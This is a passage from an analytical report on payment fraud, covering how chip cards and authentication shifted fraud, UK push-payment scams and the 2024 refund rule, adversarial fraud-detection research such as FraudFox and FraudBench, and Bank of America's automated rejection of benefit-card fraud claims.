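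The United States switched to chip cards a decade after Britain, so its figures are a useful check on the British ones. The chip's share of in-person card spending rose from 3.2% in 2015 to 26.4% in 2016, and losses from counterfeit cards fell from $3 billion to $2.6 billion, according to the Federal Reserve (2018). Over the same year, the fraud rate on remote card payments rose by more than three cents per $100 to 15.45 cents, according to ABA Banking Journal (2018). The rate for all card payments barely changed, falling from 13.55 to 13.46 cents. The American figures are better evidence of a move online than the British ones because a rate already allows for growth in spending. They suggest that almost all the fraud that chips stopped in person in the first year moved online.

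Later American data are harder to interpret. *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (Hayashi, 2026) found that the remote fraud rate on debit cards was still rising in 2023, eight years after the switch began. A single shift of criminals from shops to websites would probably not take that long. *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration* (Hayashi, 2025) found that the counterfeit fraud rate did not fall on one of the two main types of debit network. Card fraud was also already growing before the chips arrived. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Federal Reserve, 2018) shows that criminals made 30.4 million fraudulent payments with credit cards in 2015, more than double the 14.0 million of three years earlier.

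Chip and PIN seems to have moved card fraud in Britain and, for a time, reduced it. Between 2004 and 2006, losses from counterfeit, lost, stolen and intercepted cards fell by £134.5 million, while losses from remote card fraud rose by £61.9 million. Even if chip and PIN caused all of that rise, it offset less than half of the fall. By 2008, fraud abroad and online had pushed total card losses 21% above their 2004 level.

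Card fraud has fallen as a share of spending since 2004. Losses were 0.141% of card turnover in 2004 and 0.095% in 2006, according to Professional Security, and had risen to 0.12% by 2008. UK Finance puts the ratio at 0.057% for 2025, which is about 60% lower than in 2004 if the industry has measured it the same way throughout. The total stolen through card fraud is 18% higher than in 2004, before allowing for inflation.

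### Passwords and one-time codes

The first major defence for online card payments was 3-D Secure, sold under names such as Verified by Visa, which asked the customer for a password at checkout. Remote card losses fell from £328.4 million in 2008 to £226.9 million in 2010, and the industry gave the passwords much of the credit. Light Blue Touchpaper suggests that the fall may reflect losses shifted to customers. At about the same time, some banks changed their terms to make customers responsible for payments made with the password. The industry's figures covered the losses of banks and merchants, so they excluded losses that banks refused to refund to customers. Nobody knows how much money this involved, but financial firms received 483,666 complaints about disputed charges in the first half of 2012.

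Even with passwords in place, remote card losses climbed to £506.4 million by 2018. From March 2022, British banks had to apply strong customer authentication to online card payments. The customer must prove their identity in two of three ways: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; or something they are, such as a fingerprint. The bank often texts a one-time passcode or asks the customer to approve the payment in its app. Many small or low-risk payments are exempt.

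Remote losses fell by 13% between 2021 and 2023, but returned to their 2021 level of £412.5 million in 2024 and rose again in 2025. Criminals had got around the passcodes by phoning or messaging cardholders whose card details they already had and tricking them into reading out a passcode. With one passcode, a criminal can add the card to a digital wallet on their own phone and approve later purchases with their own fingerprint or face.

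Some of the fraud may also have moved to card accounts. From 2021 to 2023, losses from criminals taking over card accounts tripled, from £15.4 million to £47.4 million. That increase equals about 60% of the fall in remote losses. Account takeovers then declined while remote fraud rose again, as would happen if the same criminals were switching between them. But the pandemic had unusual effects on shopping and fraud in 2021, and loss totals don't show who committed the crimes.

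Thefts have also become smaller and more numerous. The average remote card fraud fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, while the number of cases more than doubled to 3.2 million. UK Finance credits authentication with reducing the average loss. But total losses were almost the same in both years because fraudsters attacked more cards.

Other countries have had more lasting success. Hayashi (2020), in *Remote Card Payment Fraud*, found that Australia, France and the United Kingdom had all reduced their remote fraud rates. The Kansas City Fed (2025) attributes the Australian and French reductions to a combination of measures, including strong authentication, machine learning, and tokens that replace card numbers, so these results do not show how much authentication alone contributed.

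### Customers who send the money themselves

A fraud model usually looks for signs that a stranger is using the account, such as a new device, an unfamiliar location, a failed password or an odd pattern of spending. In authorised push payment fraud, the customer logs in from their own phone at home and approves the transfer with a face scan, so every identity check correctly passes. But the customer is wrong about who will receive the money or what it will pay for, and the bank has no direct record of what the customer believes.

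The bank can still look for an unusual amount, a new payee or an account that the customer is suddenly emptying. But people also make large payments to new payees when they buy a car or hire a builder. Criminals can also build up a payment history slowly. In 2025, victims of romance scams, in which the criminal pretends to be in a relationship with the victim, made an average of 9.7 payments each, usually starting with small ones. By the time the criminal asks for a large payment, their account is a familiar payee and the earlier payments are part of the customer's normal behaviour.

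These scams are also rare among ordinary transfers. Victims made 486,050 scam payments in 2025 over Faster Payments, the network that carries most British bank transfers. It handles roughly five billion transfers a year, so about one in 10,000 was a scam. A model with an 80% detection rate and a 0.5% false-positive rate, like the example in the first section, would raise about 63 alerts for each scam it caught and interrupt about 25 million honest payments a year.

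UK Finance sorts the scams into eight types. In the first four types in this table, the victim pays the person they meant to pay, but the goods, investment or relationship is fake. In the others, the criminal poses as someone the victim trusts and gets them to send the money to the wrong account.

| Type of scam | Losses 2021, £m | Losses 2025, £m | Change in cases, 2024–25 | Losses returned, 2025 |
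|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 64.1 | 118.1 | +5% | 78% |
| Investment | 171.7 | 221.5 | +26% | 48% |
| Romance | 30.9 | 39.2 | +22% | 67% |
| Advance fee | 32.1 | 58.4 | +38% | 60% |
| Invoice and mandate | 56.7 | 41.3 | −2% | 48% |
| Posing as the victim's chief executive | 12.7 | 5.6 | −29% | 20% |
| Posing as police or bank staff | 137.3 | 55.5 | −23% | 80% |
| Posing as another organisation | 77.5 | 36.9 | −7% | 80% |

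Between 2021 and 2025, losses from redirected payments fell by about £145 million, while losses from fake sellers, investments, relationships and fees rose by about £138 million, so the total hardly changed. This looks like displacement within a single channel, but part of the rise comes from delays in recording losses. Victims of investment and romance scams may take years to realise what has happened, and UK Finance counts the loss only when a bank confirms the fraud, so some of the losses recorded in 2025 come from scams that began much earlier.

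In the first half of 2026, authorised push payment losses were 22% higher than a year before, while unauthorised losses were 2% lower. The two totals are now almost equal. Most of the rise in authorised losses seems to have come in the second half of 2025. Losses in those six months were about £317 million (the 2025 total minus the first half), nearly the same as the £316 million lost in the first half of 2026.

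Nobody can say how much of this fraud came from criminals who had given up on cards, because comparable figures begin only in 2020, after chip and PIN and the first online passwords. Combined losses from both kinds of fraud rose by 6% between 2020 and 2025, from £1.20 billion to £1.28 billion. Most of the annual changes within that total were much larger than the change in the total.

### Name checks, warnings and delays

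British banks first tried to correct the customer's false belief before the money left. Confirmation of payee, which the largest banks introduced in 2020, compares the name the customer types with the name on the receiving account. If someone tries to pay their solicitor and the account belongs to a stranger, the bank shows a warning. The check suits redirected payments, and UK Finance suggests it may help explain their decline. It does little against a fake investment company that has an account in its own name.

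Banks also show warnings written for particular scams, for example that a real bank will never ask a customer to move money to a "safe account". UK Finance thinks these messages and its advertising campaigns probably caused the fall in scams by people posing as police or bank staff. The timing fits, but the figures cover the whole country and don't include a comparison group of customers who saw no warnings. Customers who trust the scammer are also likely to ignore the warnings, and some criminals tell victims in advance what the warning will say and how to answer it.

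A delay gives the customer time to speak to someone else. Since October 2024, British law has let banks delay a suspicious payment by up to 72 extra hours while they investigate. In branches, staff can call the police under the Banking Protocol. They made 12,034 such calls in 2025, which UK Finance says prevented £58.8 million in losses, or almost £4,900 per call. Help from branch staff is hard to extend to most victims, because branch payments made up only 6% of authorised push payment losses in 2025. Mobile banking accounted for 52%, up from 23% in 2020.

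The receiving account is often better evidence of fraud than the customer's behaviour. A criminal needs an account to collect the money, and it often belongs to a money mule, who lets others pass stolen money through it. A new account that receives transfers from several strangers and sends the money on within minutes looks suspicious, even if each payment looks normal to the bank that sent it. The sending bank cannot see this pattern alone, so banks have to share information or buy a score from a company that combines their data. UK Finance reports that banks disrupted 12,438 mules in 2025, and that sharing more than 929,000 intelligence records saved only £4.9 million, or about £5 per record.

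Some useful signs of fraud come from outside banking. Mobile networks now send some banks a signal that can show, for example, that a customer is on a suspicious phone call while making a transfer. In a trial with one large online platform, information shared by the industry raised detection of fraudulent adverts by 30%. Victims reported that 66% of scams in 2025 began online and 17% by phone or text, though they do not always know how a scam started.

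UK Finance says banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025, but it gives no such figure for authorised payments. As the previous section explained, a blocked payment has no outcome to show whether it was fraud, so some of the money counted as "prevented fraud" may have been honest payments.

### The refund rule of October 2024

Until October 2024, a victim of authorised push payment fraud had no general right to a refund, though many banks had signed a voluntary code. The Payment Systems Regulator then required banks and other payment companies to reimburse victims. The rule covers individuals, charities and very small businesses that send money to another British account over Faster Payments. The Bank of England applies matching rules to CHAPS, the system for large transfers. Victims can claim up to £85,000 and must do so within 13 months of the payment. The sending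 and receiving companies each pay half.

A company can refuse the claim if the customer was party to the fraud or was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning from the bank without good reason. The negligence exception does not apply to vulnerable customers whose circumstances left them less able to protect themselves. The company may also deduct up to £100 from a refund unless the customer is vulnerable. The rule does not cover disputes with genuine traders over poor goods or late delivery, international payments, or transfers between two accounts at the same bank.

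Early reports suggested that victims were getting back 86% of the money covered, about £27 million, according to Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running*. UK Finance puts the share at 88% for the first year, and Computer Weekly cites the regulator's total of £173 million reimbursed. Together these imply covered losses of about £197 million, about a third of the £576.4 million that UK Finance recorded for 2025. The periods differ by a few months, but most of the gap must come from losses the rule doesn't cover.

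UK Finance's wider figures show a smaller improvement. Banks returned 62% of all authorised push payment losses in 2023, 56% in 2024, 61% in 2025 and 65% in the first half of 2026. The 2025 share was no higher than in 2023, when the voluntary code applied. The share returned to victims of purchase scams rose from 61% in 2024 to 78% in 2025. Victims of investment scams recovered 48%, perhaps because they had sent more of their money abroad or before the rule began.

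Which? (2026), a consumer group, pointed to sharp rises in losses on transfers that the rule does not cover. Losses on international and same-bank payments rose from £28.5 million in 2023 to £78.8 million in 2025, accounting for 43% of the total increase. This could be another case of displacement, but international losses had already almost doubled in 2024, when the rule was in force for only the last three months. Faster Payments still accounted for 80% of losses in 2025.

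#### Liability and detection

The case for making banks pay follows from the cost rule in the first section, under which a bank should block a payment if the chance of fraud exceeds c / (c + L). Suppose a wrong block costs the bank £10 and a customer wants to send £2,000. If the customer bears the whole loss, L is close to zero for the bank, so it has little financial reason to stop even an obvious scam. If the bank must pay half, L is £1,000 and the threshold drops to about 1%. Making the receiving bank pay the other half gives it a reason to look for mules among its own customers.

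Earlier British experience gives this argument some support. Light Blue Touchpaper notes that the industry spent £1–2 billion on chip and PIN, which mainly protected banks from losses in shops, but much less on preventing remote fraud, where the losses were spread across many merchants. Banks also bear most of the cost of unauthorised fraud. UK Finance says they fully refund customers in over 98% of cases.

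The same incentive leads banks to stop more honest payments. A bank that interrupts every payment with more than a 1% chance of fraud will stop some that are almost 99% likely to be honest. Much of the harm falls on customers, who miss purchases or get locked out of their accounts. UK Finance's annual report does not count the honest payments that banks blocked or delayed, so we can't tell from its figures whether the rule has made this worse.

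Fraud losses rose by 19% in 2025, after the rule took effect, and UK Finance argues that refunds help victims but do not stop the crime. UK Finance has an interest in that conclusion, because it represents the companies that pay the refunds and wants technology and telecoms companies to contribute. The rule is also difficult to judge from national totals, since losses might have risen even more without it. The regulator's surveys of victims do not settle the question either. The 2025 survey asked about fraud since November 2024, while the previous one covered 2019 to 2024, so differences between their answers may partly reflect how well people remembered (Payment Systems Regulator, 2025).

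#### Refunds and customers' care

Critics of the rule worry about moral hazard, where customers take fewer precautions because they expect a refund. The excess of up to £100 and the exception for gross negligence are meant to limit this, but the excess matters little to someone about to send £20,000, and companies do not have to charge it.

The figures so far give this objection little support. The two types of scam with the highest refund rates, both of which involve posing as a trusted organisation, became less common in 2025. Investment scams became much more common even though victims recovered less than half their money. Purchase scams are probably the best test, because their refund rate rose sharply and buyers can often avoid them with simple precautions. Purchase scam cases grew by 7% in 2024 and by only 5% in 2025. They reached about 95,000 in the first half of 2026, somewhat above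 the half-yearly average for 2025.

None of this rules out moral hazard. Many customers may not know about the rule, and criminals choose which scams to attempt. A careless customer still has to file a claim, wait for the money and explain how they were deceived, which most people would rather avoid.

### Generative AI in scams

City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* reports UK Finance's view that AI has created a "lower barrier for entry" for criminals. AI can write fluent messages in large numbers and imitate the faces and voices of celebrities or relatives. Which? also blames AI for the growth in scams. This explanation is plausible, but UK Finance records the type of scam and where it began, not whether the criminal used AI, so its statistics don't measure how much AI has added to losses.

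Losses from criminals posing as a company's chief executive fell by 53% in 2025, and losses from those posing as police or bank staff fell by 18%. These falls suggest that cloned voices and fake video were not the main cause of the growth, because scams that depend on impersonating a particular person should otherwise have grown quickly. But the scams that did grow rely more on false adverts, online shops and dating profiles, which AI can also produce easily. Better defences may also have hidden an increase in attempted impersonation, because the statistics count only cases in which someone lost money.

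In a foreword to UK Finance's report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud detection, describe criminals using AI to personalise scams and create deepfakes that pass identity checks. BioCatch found a 62% rise in scam attempts in 2025 across nine British financial institutions. That figure counts attempts, which official loss figures leave out, but it comes from the company's own detection system and includes scams that didn't use AI. To measure AI's share, investigators would need to find out how criminals produced the messages, calls or adverts, and most victims can't tell them.

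## FraudFox and the problem of opponents who adapt

British banks mostly responded to fraudsters' new methods after losses had risen. They would lose less if they could predict how fraudsters would react to a defence before choosing it. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats this problem as a game. One player picks a detection rule, and the other can spend resources to disguise harmful cases so that they get past it. The first player therefore looks for a rule that will still work on the disguised cases. Methods for handling concept drift allow for data that changes over time, but in this game the changes also depend on the detection rule.

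### What each side gains and loses

Let x be a payment as a fraudster would normally make it, and x′ the same payment after any disguise. For each fraudulent payment,

fraudster's payoff = G − W(x, x′) if the bank approves x′, and −W(x, x′) if it does not,

where G is the gain from an approved fraud and W is the cost of the disguise. For every payment, fraudulent or genuine,

bank's payoff = U(decision, truth) − V,

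where U is positive for a correct decision and negative for a mistake, and V is the cost of collecting the information that the rule uses. Each side wants the highest average payoff. Genuine customers do not disguise anything, and a fraudster does so only if G is greater than W.

Suppose 100 of a bank's 10,000 daily payments are fraudulent. Each fraud that gets through earns the fraudster $200 and costs the bank $200, while each wrong block costs the bank $10. The bank is choosing between a rule that blocks payments made at night and one that blocks orders to an address the cardholder has never used. A fraudster can get around the night rule for $5, but getting around the address rule costs $250.

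| Rule | Wrong blocks | Frauds missed yesterday | Bank's cost yesterday | Frauds missed tomorrow | Bank's cost tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | $20,000 | 100 | $20,000 |
| Block night payments | 100 | 20 | $5,000 | 100 | $21,000 |
| Block new addresses | 300 | 40 | $11,000 | 40 | $11,000 |

The night rule does best on yesterday's data, but once the bank adopts it, every night-time fraudster pays $5 to evade it and keep $200, leaving the bank worse off than with no rule. The address rule looked twice as expensive, but it keeps working because no fraudster will pay $250 to gain $200. It would also fail if each fraud were worth $1,000.

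Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on 2,893 emails from a linguistics mailing list, of which 481 were spam. An ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the same filter missed all 481. A filter designed to anticipate the added words missed 93 and blocked no genuine email. It missed 164 when the spammer could replace words with synonyms, while the ordinary filter missed 408.

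In these tests each side knew the other's costs and payoffs, and the spammer believed that the filter was still the ordinary one. A real bank can only guess what a new method would cost a fraudster. When the researchers let both sides keep adapting, the game never settled. Words that the spammer added to look harmless became signs of spam, so the spammer stopped using them. The filter then stopped treating them as signs of spam, and they became useful to the spammer again. The night rule could go through the same cycle. After fraud moves to the daytime, the new training data contains no fraud at night, so a retrained model stops treating night as a sign of fraud.

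Researchers at the University of Virginia later applied this approach to real card payments. They worked out the fraudster's best strategy against a simple model, assumed that fraudsters would adopt it, and improved the model accordingly. *Detecting Fraud in Adversarial Environments* (Mead, Lewris and colleagues, 2018) reports that earlier models that allowed for fraudsters' changing behaviour did better than those that ignored it.

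### When honest people adapt as well

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) modified the game so that the detector publishes its rule first and everyone, including honest people, can respond to it. The paper's example is a school that admits children partly by the number of books in their parents' home, because that number predicts success. Parents who learn of the rule can buy more books.

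Their main result covers cases where the cost of a change depends only on how much more expensive the new position is than the old one. The best rule is a single threshold, raised by the amount people can afford to move. Suppose a lender wants to accept applicants with a true score of at least 600, and anyone can afford to add up to 30 points. It should set the threshold at 630. Applicants who start at 600 or above can reach it and the others cannot, so the lender sorts them correctly. However, qualified applicants who start below 630 have to pay for points that give the lender no useful information. When costs can take any form, Hardt and colleagues proved that even finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, which means there is probably no efficient method that always works.

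A bank can likewise set its threshold for where fraudsters will end up after they respond to it. Some of the burden will again fall on its honest customers. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers made only small changes and the assumed difficulty of each change was partly wrong. The researchers had chosen the difficulty values themselves, though, and called the exact numbers "rather arbitrary".

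### How FraudFox weighs its risk scores

*FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to decide which orders to pass and which to send to investigators. Amazon is a retailer, so it loses goods when it misses a fraud, and it can hold a parcel while someone checks the order. Otherwise its problem is much like a bank's. Few orders are fraudulent, investigators can check only some orders, and fraudsters probe the system to find out what gets through.

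Several separate risk modules assess each order. FraudFox multiplies each module's output by a weight, adds up the results to get a total T, and converts the total into a fraud score between 0 and 1:

fraud score = e^T / (1 + e^T).

The best weights change as fraudsters change their methods. To keep up, FraudFox uses an extended Kalman filter, a version of a 1960s signal-processing technique for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements. The filter stores an estimate of each weight and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. When a label arrives (1 for fraud, 0 for honest), it makes the correction

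new weights = old weights + a × K × (label − fraud score).

K, the Kalman gain, is larger when the weights are more uncertain. The factor a is 1 in an ordinary filter.

Suppose two modules each have a weight of 1. For one order, the first returns 2, which points to fraud, and the second returns −1, which points away from it. The total is 1, so the fraud score is 73%. If the order turns out to be legitimate and each weight has a variance of 0.1, the first module's weight falls to 0.87 and the second's rises to 1.07. The same order would then score 66%.

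An ordinary filter's uncertainty shrinks with every label, so each new label changes the weights less. This makes the filter slow to respond when fraudsters change their methods. Butler and colleagues therefore let the parameter a vary with the time since the customer placed the order. The uncertainty changes by an amount proportional to a × (a − 2), so it shrinks when a is 1, stays the same when a is 2, and grows when a is above 2. When it grows, the filter relies more on the newest orders and gradually discounts older ones.

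FraudFox also gives some labelled orders more influence than others. Fraudsters who test a system tend to settle just below the boundary at which it would investigate them, so an order at distance D from that boundary gets the weight

β × e^(−αD),

where α and β are settings that Amazon can adjust. An order right at the boundary gets the full weight β, and one at a distance of 1/α gets 37% of it. This is the part of FraudFox that deals most directly with opponents who respond to its rule. But it does not estimate what a new method would cost a fraudster, as Dalvi and colleagues' classifier does. It only learns faster from the orders where new methods are likely to appear, and it still needs labels for them.

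### Passing or investigating an order

FraudFox sets the boundary by comparing the expected profit from passing an order with that from investigating it. Let v be the price, m the profit margin, d the share of the price lost if the order is fraudulent, c the cost of an investigation, and f the cost of annoying an honest customer.

| | Honest order | Fraudulent order |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | v × m | −v × d |
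| Investigate | −c − f | −c |

Passing the order is better when

fraud score < (v × m + c + f) / (v × (m + d) + f).

With a margin of 10%, a loss of 90%, and costs of $5 for an investigation and $10 for annoyance, FraudFox would investigate a $50 order if its fraud score were above 33%. The threshold falls to 12.7% for a $500 order and 10.3% for a $5,000 order.

Under the cost rule in the first section, the threshold approaches zero as the amount at stake rises. Here it never falls below 10%, the profit margin, because the formula treats every honest order sent to an investigator as a lost sale. If investigators cleared honest orders and the sales went ahead, the threshold for the $500 order would be 3.3%. Butler and colleagues say they simplified the real system for this calculation, so Amazon's actual thresholds may differ.

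The number of available investigators also changes from month to month, so FraudFox trains many versions in advance, with different values of α and β and different mixes of fraudulent and honest examples. For each version, it records the number of investigations and the dollars of fraud caught per investigation. It keeps a version only if no other does better on both measures. The remaining versions form a Pareto front, from which managers choose when their limits on investigations or losses change.

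### Evidence that FraudFox works

Butler and colleagues report one controlled test, which they call a sanity check, on artificial data with two modules. One module was almost perfect and the other almost random until step 30, when their accuracy was swapped. Losses rose immediately and stayed high when the weights were fixed, but FraudFox recovered, and it recovered faster with forgetting. The test shows that the filter can follow a sudden change, but the simulated modules did not respond to FraudFox's decisions as fraudsters would.

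The live evidence is a chart of losses from missed fraud in the part of Amazon's system where FraudFox runs. Losses are lower with FraudFox than without it, but the chart has been smoothed and the researchers do not say how large the reduction was. They also do not disclose the number of orders or modules, the false-positive rate, or how long labels take to arrive. They do not describe a randomised comparison like Ant International's, or test whether the extra weight for orders near the boundary helps. These gaps make FraudFox weak evidence of how well an adaptive system works, though it is still a clear example of how to design one.

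### Testing models against realistic opponents

A company can also test a model against a simulated opponent before using it. Much of the research on such tests comes from image recognition, where the opponent can slightly change any part of the picture. But in financial records, some combinations of values are impossible, and the fraudster controls only some of the fields. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these limits matter on four public datasets, with each test run three times.

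On a set of loan records, a simulated opponent that was free to create impossible loans produced an average of only 3.7 valid records that changed a neural network's decision. Nearly all its other successes were impossible, for example because the instalments did not match the interest rate. When the researchers restricted the opponent to possible loans from the start, it produced 2,832.3 valid successes. A company that ran only the unrestricted test and discarded the impossible records might therefore wrongly conclude that its model was safe.

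On a set of online payments, the limits had the opposite effect. An opponent restricted to valid records succeeded 93.7 times, but only 4.3 times when it also could not alter fields outside a fraudster's control. The results differed because the loan model relied heavily on facts that applicants report themselves, while the payment model relied more on information that a fraudster cannot change.

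The table gives the neural network's PR-AUC, a summary of its precision across all detection rates. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores about the base rate.

| Data | No opponent | Opponent without limits | Opponent with real-world limits | Same limits, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.412 | 0.453 |
| Loans | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.316 |
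| Simulated card payments | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.501 | 0.577 |

An opponent without limits made the payment model look almost useless, but a realistic opponent barely affected it. The loan model did worse than random guessing in both cases, since about 20% of the loans were bad. The researchers could not apply real-world limits to the fourth dataset, which contains real card payments, because its fields are anonymised.

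The choice of test also changed which model looked best. On the online payments, the neural network did better than boosted trees and a combination of models when the opponent had no limits, but it came last once the researchers removed the impossible records.

Adversarial training, in which the model also learns from simulated disguised cases, was the best defence on all three datasets in the table. A simpler defence that trimmed extreme values made no difference on the loan dataset and made results worse on the other two. But adversarial training can reduce performance when nobody is attacking. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of it on real card payments for the fraud detection company Feedzai. This version prevented performance losses of about 30% under attack and reduced performance by less than 7% when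 there was no attack.

FraudBench limits how much the opponent can change but assigns no cost to the changes. It can therefore show that a disguise would work, but not whether it would be worth the money to a fraudster.

### Keeping the rule secret

Secrecy can help, because a fraudster who does not know about the night rule has no reason to avoid it. But Hardt and colleagues warn that "secrecy is not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from which payments are approved or declined. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, simulated this with public card-fraud data. In the simulation, people shared the decisions they had received, and 5% of the reports were wrong. Hiding a single fixed model helped at first, but the benefit disappeared within 100 reports.

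Secrecy can even increase a detector's own mistakes. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the price of opacity as

error rate when people respond to their guess at a secret rule − error rate when they respond to the published rule.

A lender can gain or lose by hiding its rule. It can lose because it no longer knows how applicants will respond, and because some qualified applicants guess wrongly and fail to make a change that would have got them accepted. In experiments on loan data, secrecy did the most harm to people with few social connections to learn from.

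Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied people who respond to an average of past rules, with older rules counting for less. They proved that hiding the current rule can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by 1 / (1 − γ), where a γ close to 1 means people have a long memory. When γ is 0.9, the multiplier is ten.

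These studies are mostly about loan and college applicants, who often have honest reasons to adapt. Few card customers change their shopping to suit a fraud model, so publishing the model would help fraudsters much more than customers. The studies therefore give a bank little reason to publish its rules, but they do suggest choosing rules that would still work after a leak. When a bank blocks a payment, secrecy also prevents the customer from finding out why or showing that the rule was wrong.

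### Choosing between models at random

Even if fraudsters know a bank's models, the bank can make its decisions hard to predict by picking a model at random for each payment. Suppose an approved fraud is worth $200, and the bank has two models. Disguising a payment to get past one of them costs $120, and disguising it to get past both costs $240. If the bank always uses the same model, the fraudster makes $80. If it picks at random, the fraudster loses money on average with either disguise, because the $120 disguise works only half the time and so brings in an average of $100, and the $240 disguise costs more than the fraud is worth.

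Random choice helps only when disguises are moderately expensive. If getting past each model cost $50, the fraudster would pay $100 to get past both, and if it cost $250, one model would be enough to deter the fraud. Geary and Gouk found a similar pattern in three public datasets. On the card-fraud data, at the disguise cost where mixing helped most, a random mix of two models was 13 percentage points more accurate than the best single model, with fraudulent and genuine payments given equal weight. Mixing more than two models added little.

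The drawback of choosing at random is that the bank may approve one customer's payment and block another customer's identical one. Geary and Gouk also note that the bank may need an audit to prove that its choices are random. Their model allows one attempt per person. If a fraudster could retry a declined payment without penalty, a 50% chance of approval would rise to 75% over two attempts, unless the bank used the same model for every retry.

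Investigating a random share of approved payments is simpler, but it is a weak deterrent. If investigators stopped every fraud they checked, checking 5% of approved payments would reduce a fraudster's expected gain from $200 to $190. In the first section's example of 10 million payments, it would also require almost 500,000 investigations.

### Retraining and independent signals

Mead and colleagues warn that fraudsters can learn to get around a model that never changes. Frequent retraining shortens the time a new fraud method works, but it leaves less time to test each version of the model, and late labels still limit how quickly a bank can respond.

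Combining several signals can make fraud more expensive without treating identical customers differently. The benefit depends on how much it costs to get around each signal. If the bank in the first example added the night rule to the address rule, the cost of evading its checks would rise only from $250 to $255, while wrong blocks could rise from 300 to 400 a day.

Several models that use the same information are not independent signals. In FraudBench, a combination of three models scored 0.030 on the online payments against the opponent with real-world limits, far below the neural network's 0.412. All three used the same fields, so a single disguise could affect them all. A bank gains more from information that the fraudster cannot easily change, such as the mobile networks' phone-call signals that some British banks now use. The bank has to pay for that information (the cost V in its payoff),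 and its honest customers give up some privacy.

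## Bank of America's frozen benefit cards

In the previous section's first example, each wrong block cost the bank $10, but a wrong block does far more harm to someone whose only money is in the blocked account. Between September 2020 and June 2021, Bank of America used an automated filter to reject fraud claims from people who received unemployment benefits on its prepaid cards, and it froze many of their accounts. The fullest public record is the *Consent Order* (2022), a settlement with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in which the bank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

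| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 September 2020 | The bank starts using the filter and freezes flagged accounts |
| 4 October to 2 December 2020 | By mistake, the bank leaves flagged accounts unfrozen |
| About 17 December 2020 | The bank freezes most of those accounts |
| 18 March 2021 | The bank switches from freezes to blocks, which cardholders can lift by proving their identity |
| 8 June 2021 | The bank stops using the filter after a court order |
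| 14 July 2022 | Two regulators fine the bank $225 million in total |

### The claim filter

The bank ran benefit cards for 12 states. Each state decided who qualified and sent the money, while the bank loaded it onto the cards and handled disputes. In California, where the Employment Development Department (EDD) ran the programme, the cards had a magnetic stripe but no chip. The bank had been putting chips on its other consumer debit cards since 2014, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs’ Motion for Class Certification* (2025). A thief who copied the stripe and learned the PIN could empty an account at a cash machine.

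When a customer reports an unauthorised transfer, US law gives the bank ten business days to investigate. The bank can take 45 days, or 90 in some cases, if it credits the customer with the disputed amount in the meantime. It also has the burden of proving that the customer authorised the transfer. Until late September 2020, Bank of America's staff might compare the location of a withdrawal with the cardholder's home, look at footage from the cash machine, or call the cardholder.

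Claims surged during the summer. From 28 September, the bank ran every claim through a filter with three indicators. If a claim met any of them, the bank automatically decided that no unauthorised transfer had occurred and did not investigate further. Public court records describe only one indicator in detail, and it covered every claim about a cash machine withdrawal. The CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million* calls the filter "a simple set of flags", so the filter was probably closer to the hand-written blocking rules described in the first section than to a trained model.

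The bank also applied the filter to old claims. In California, it reversed refunds on more than 11,000 claims that it had already investigated and paid. One cardholder reported $1,000 stolen in July 2020 and received a permanent refund in September. The bank took the money back in October, leaving his account below zero, and then used his new benefit payments to cover the shortfall.

Nationwide, the bank used the filter to deny about 188,000 claims from people who, under the order's definitions, were entitled to benefits and wrongly refused. The order does not include the number of fraudulent claims the filter stopped, so the filter's precision and false-positive rate cannot be calculated.

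### Disputing a decision

A cardholder with a frozen account could neither spend the benefits in it nor receive new ones. The bank's denial letters in California mentioned suspected fraud but not the freeze. From December 2020, the bank also sent a letter about the freeze several days after it took effect, though some cardholders never received one.

Californians could file a claim only by phone. Between September and December 2020, cardholders nationwide waited more than an hour on average to reach the claims department, which was closed on Sundays. To unfreeze an account, Californians generally had to prove their identity to EDD instead of the bank. EDD had about 1,400 staff to handle 6.7 million calls a week in July 2020, and in August it answered and resolved only 1% of calls. The bank was in frequent contact with EDD that summer but did not tell it about the filter. Until March 2021,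 the bank made exceptions only for hardship complaints that reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media.

One plaintiff said in a declaration, summarised by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, that he spent about eleven hours on the phone before he could report $1,800 in stolen withdrawals. The bank denied his claim five days later, froze his account for 91 days, and then blocked it for another four weeks. He got the $1,800 back 164 days after filing the claim. Another plaintiff said a bank representative told him that no human had ever looked at his claim. No court has tested these allegations at trial, but the bank eventually refunded the disputed money to all nine named plaintiffs.

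ABC7 News reported in 2021 that the bank had received about 250,000 fraud claims on California cards and rejected 150,000. About 27,000 cardholders appealed, and 15,000 of them, or 56%, won refunds. The successful appeals show that at least 10% of the rejections were wrong. The 56% cannot be taken as the error rate for all rejections, because people with strong evidence may have been more likely to appeal, and many honest cardholders may have given up while on the phone.

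### The bank's defence

A Bank of America employee's declaration cites estimates that criminals had stolen more than $32 billion in unemployment benefits in California by January 2021. The bank called the fraud it was dealing with "perhaps the largest epidemic of consumer financial fraud in U.S. history", according to American Banker's *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims*.

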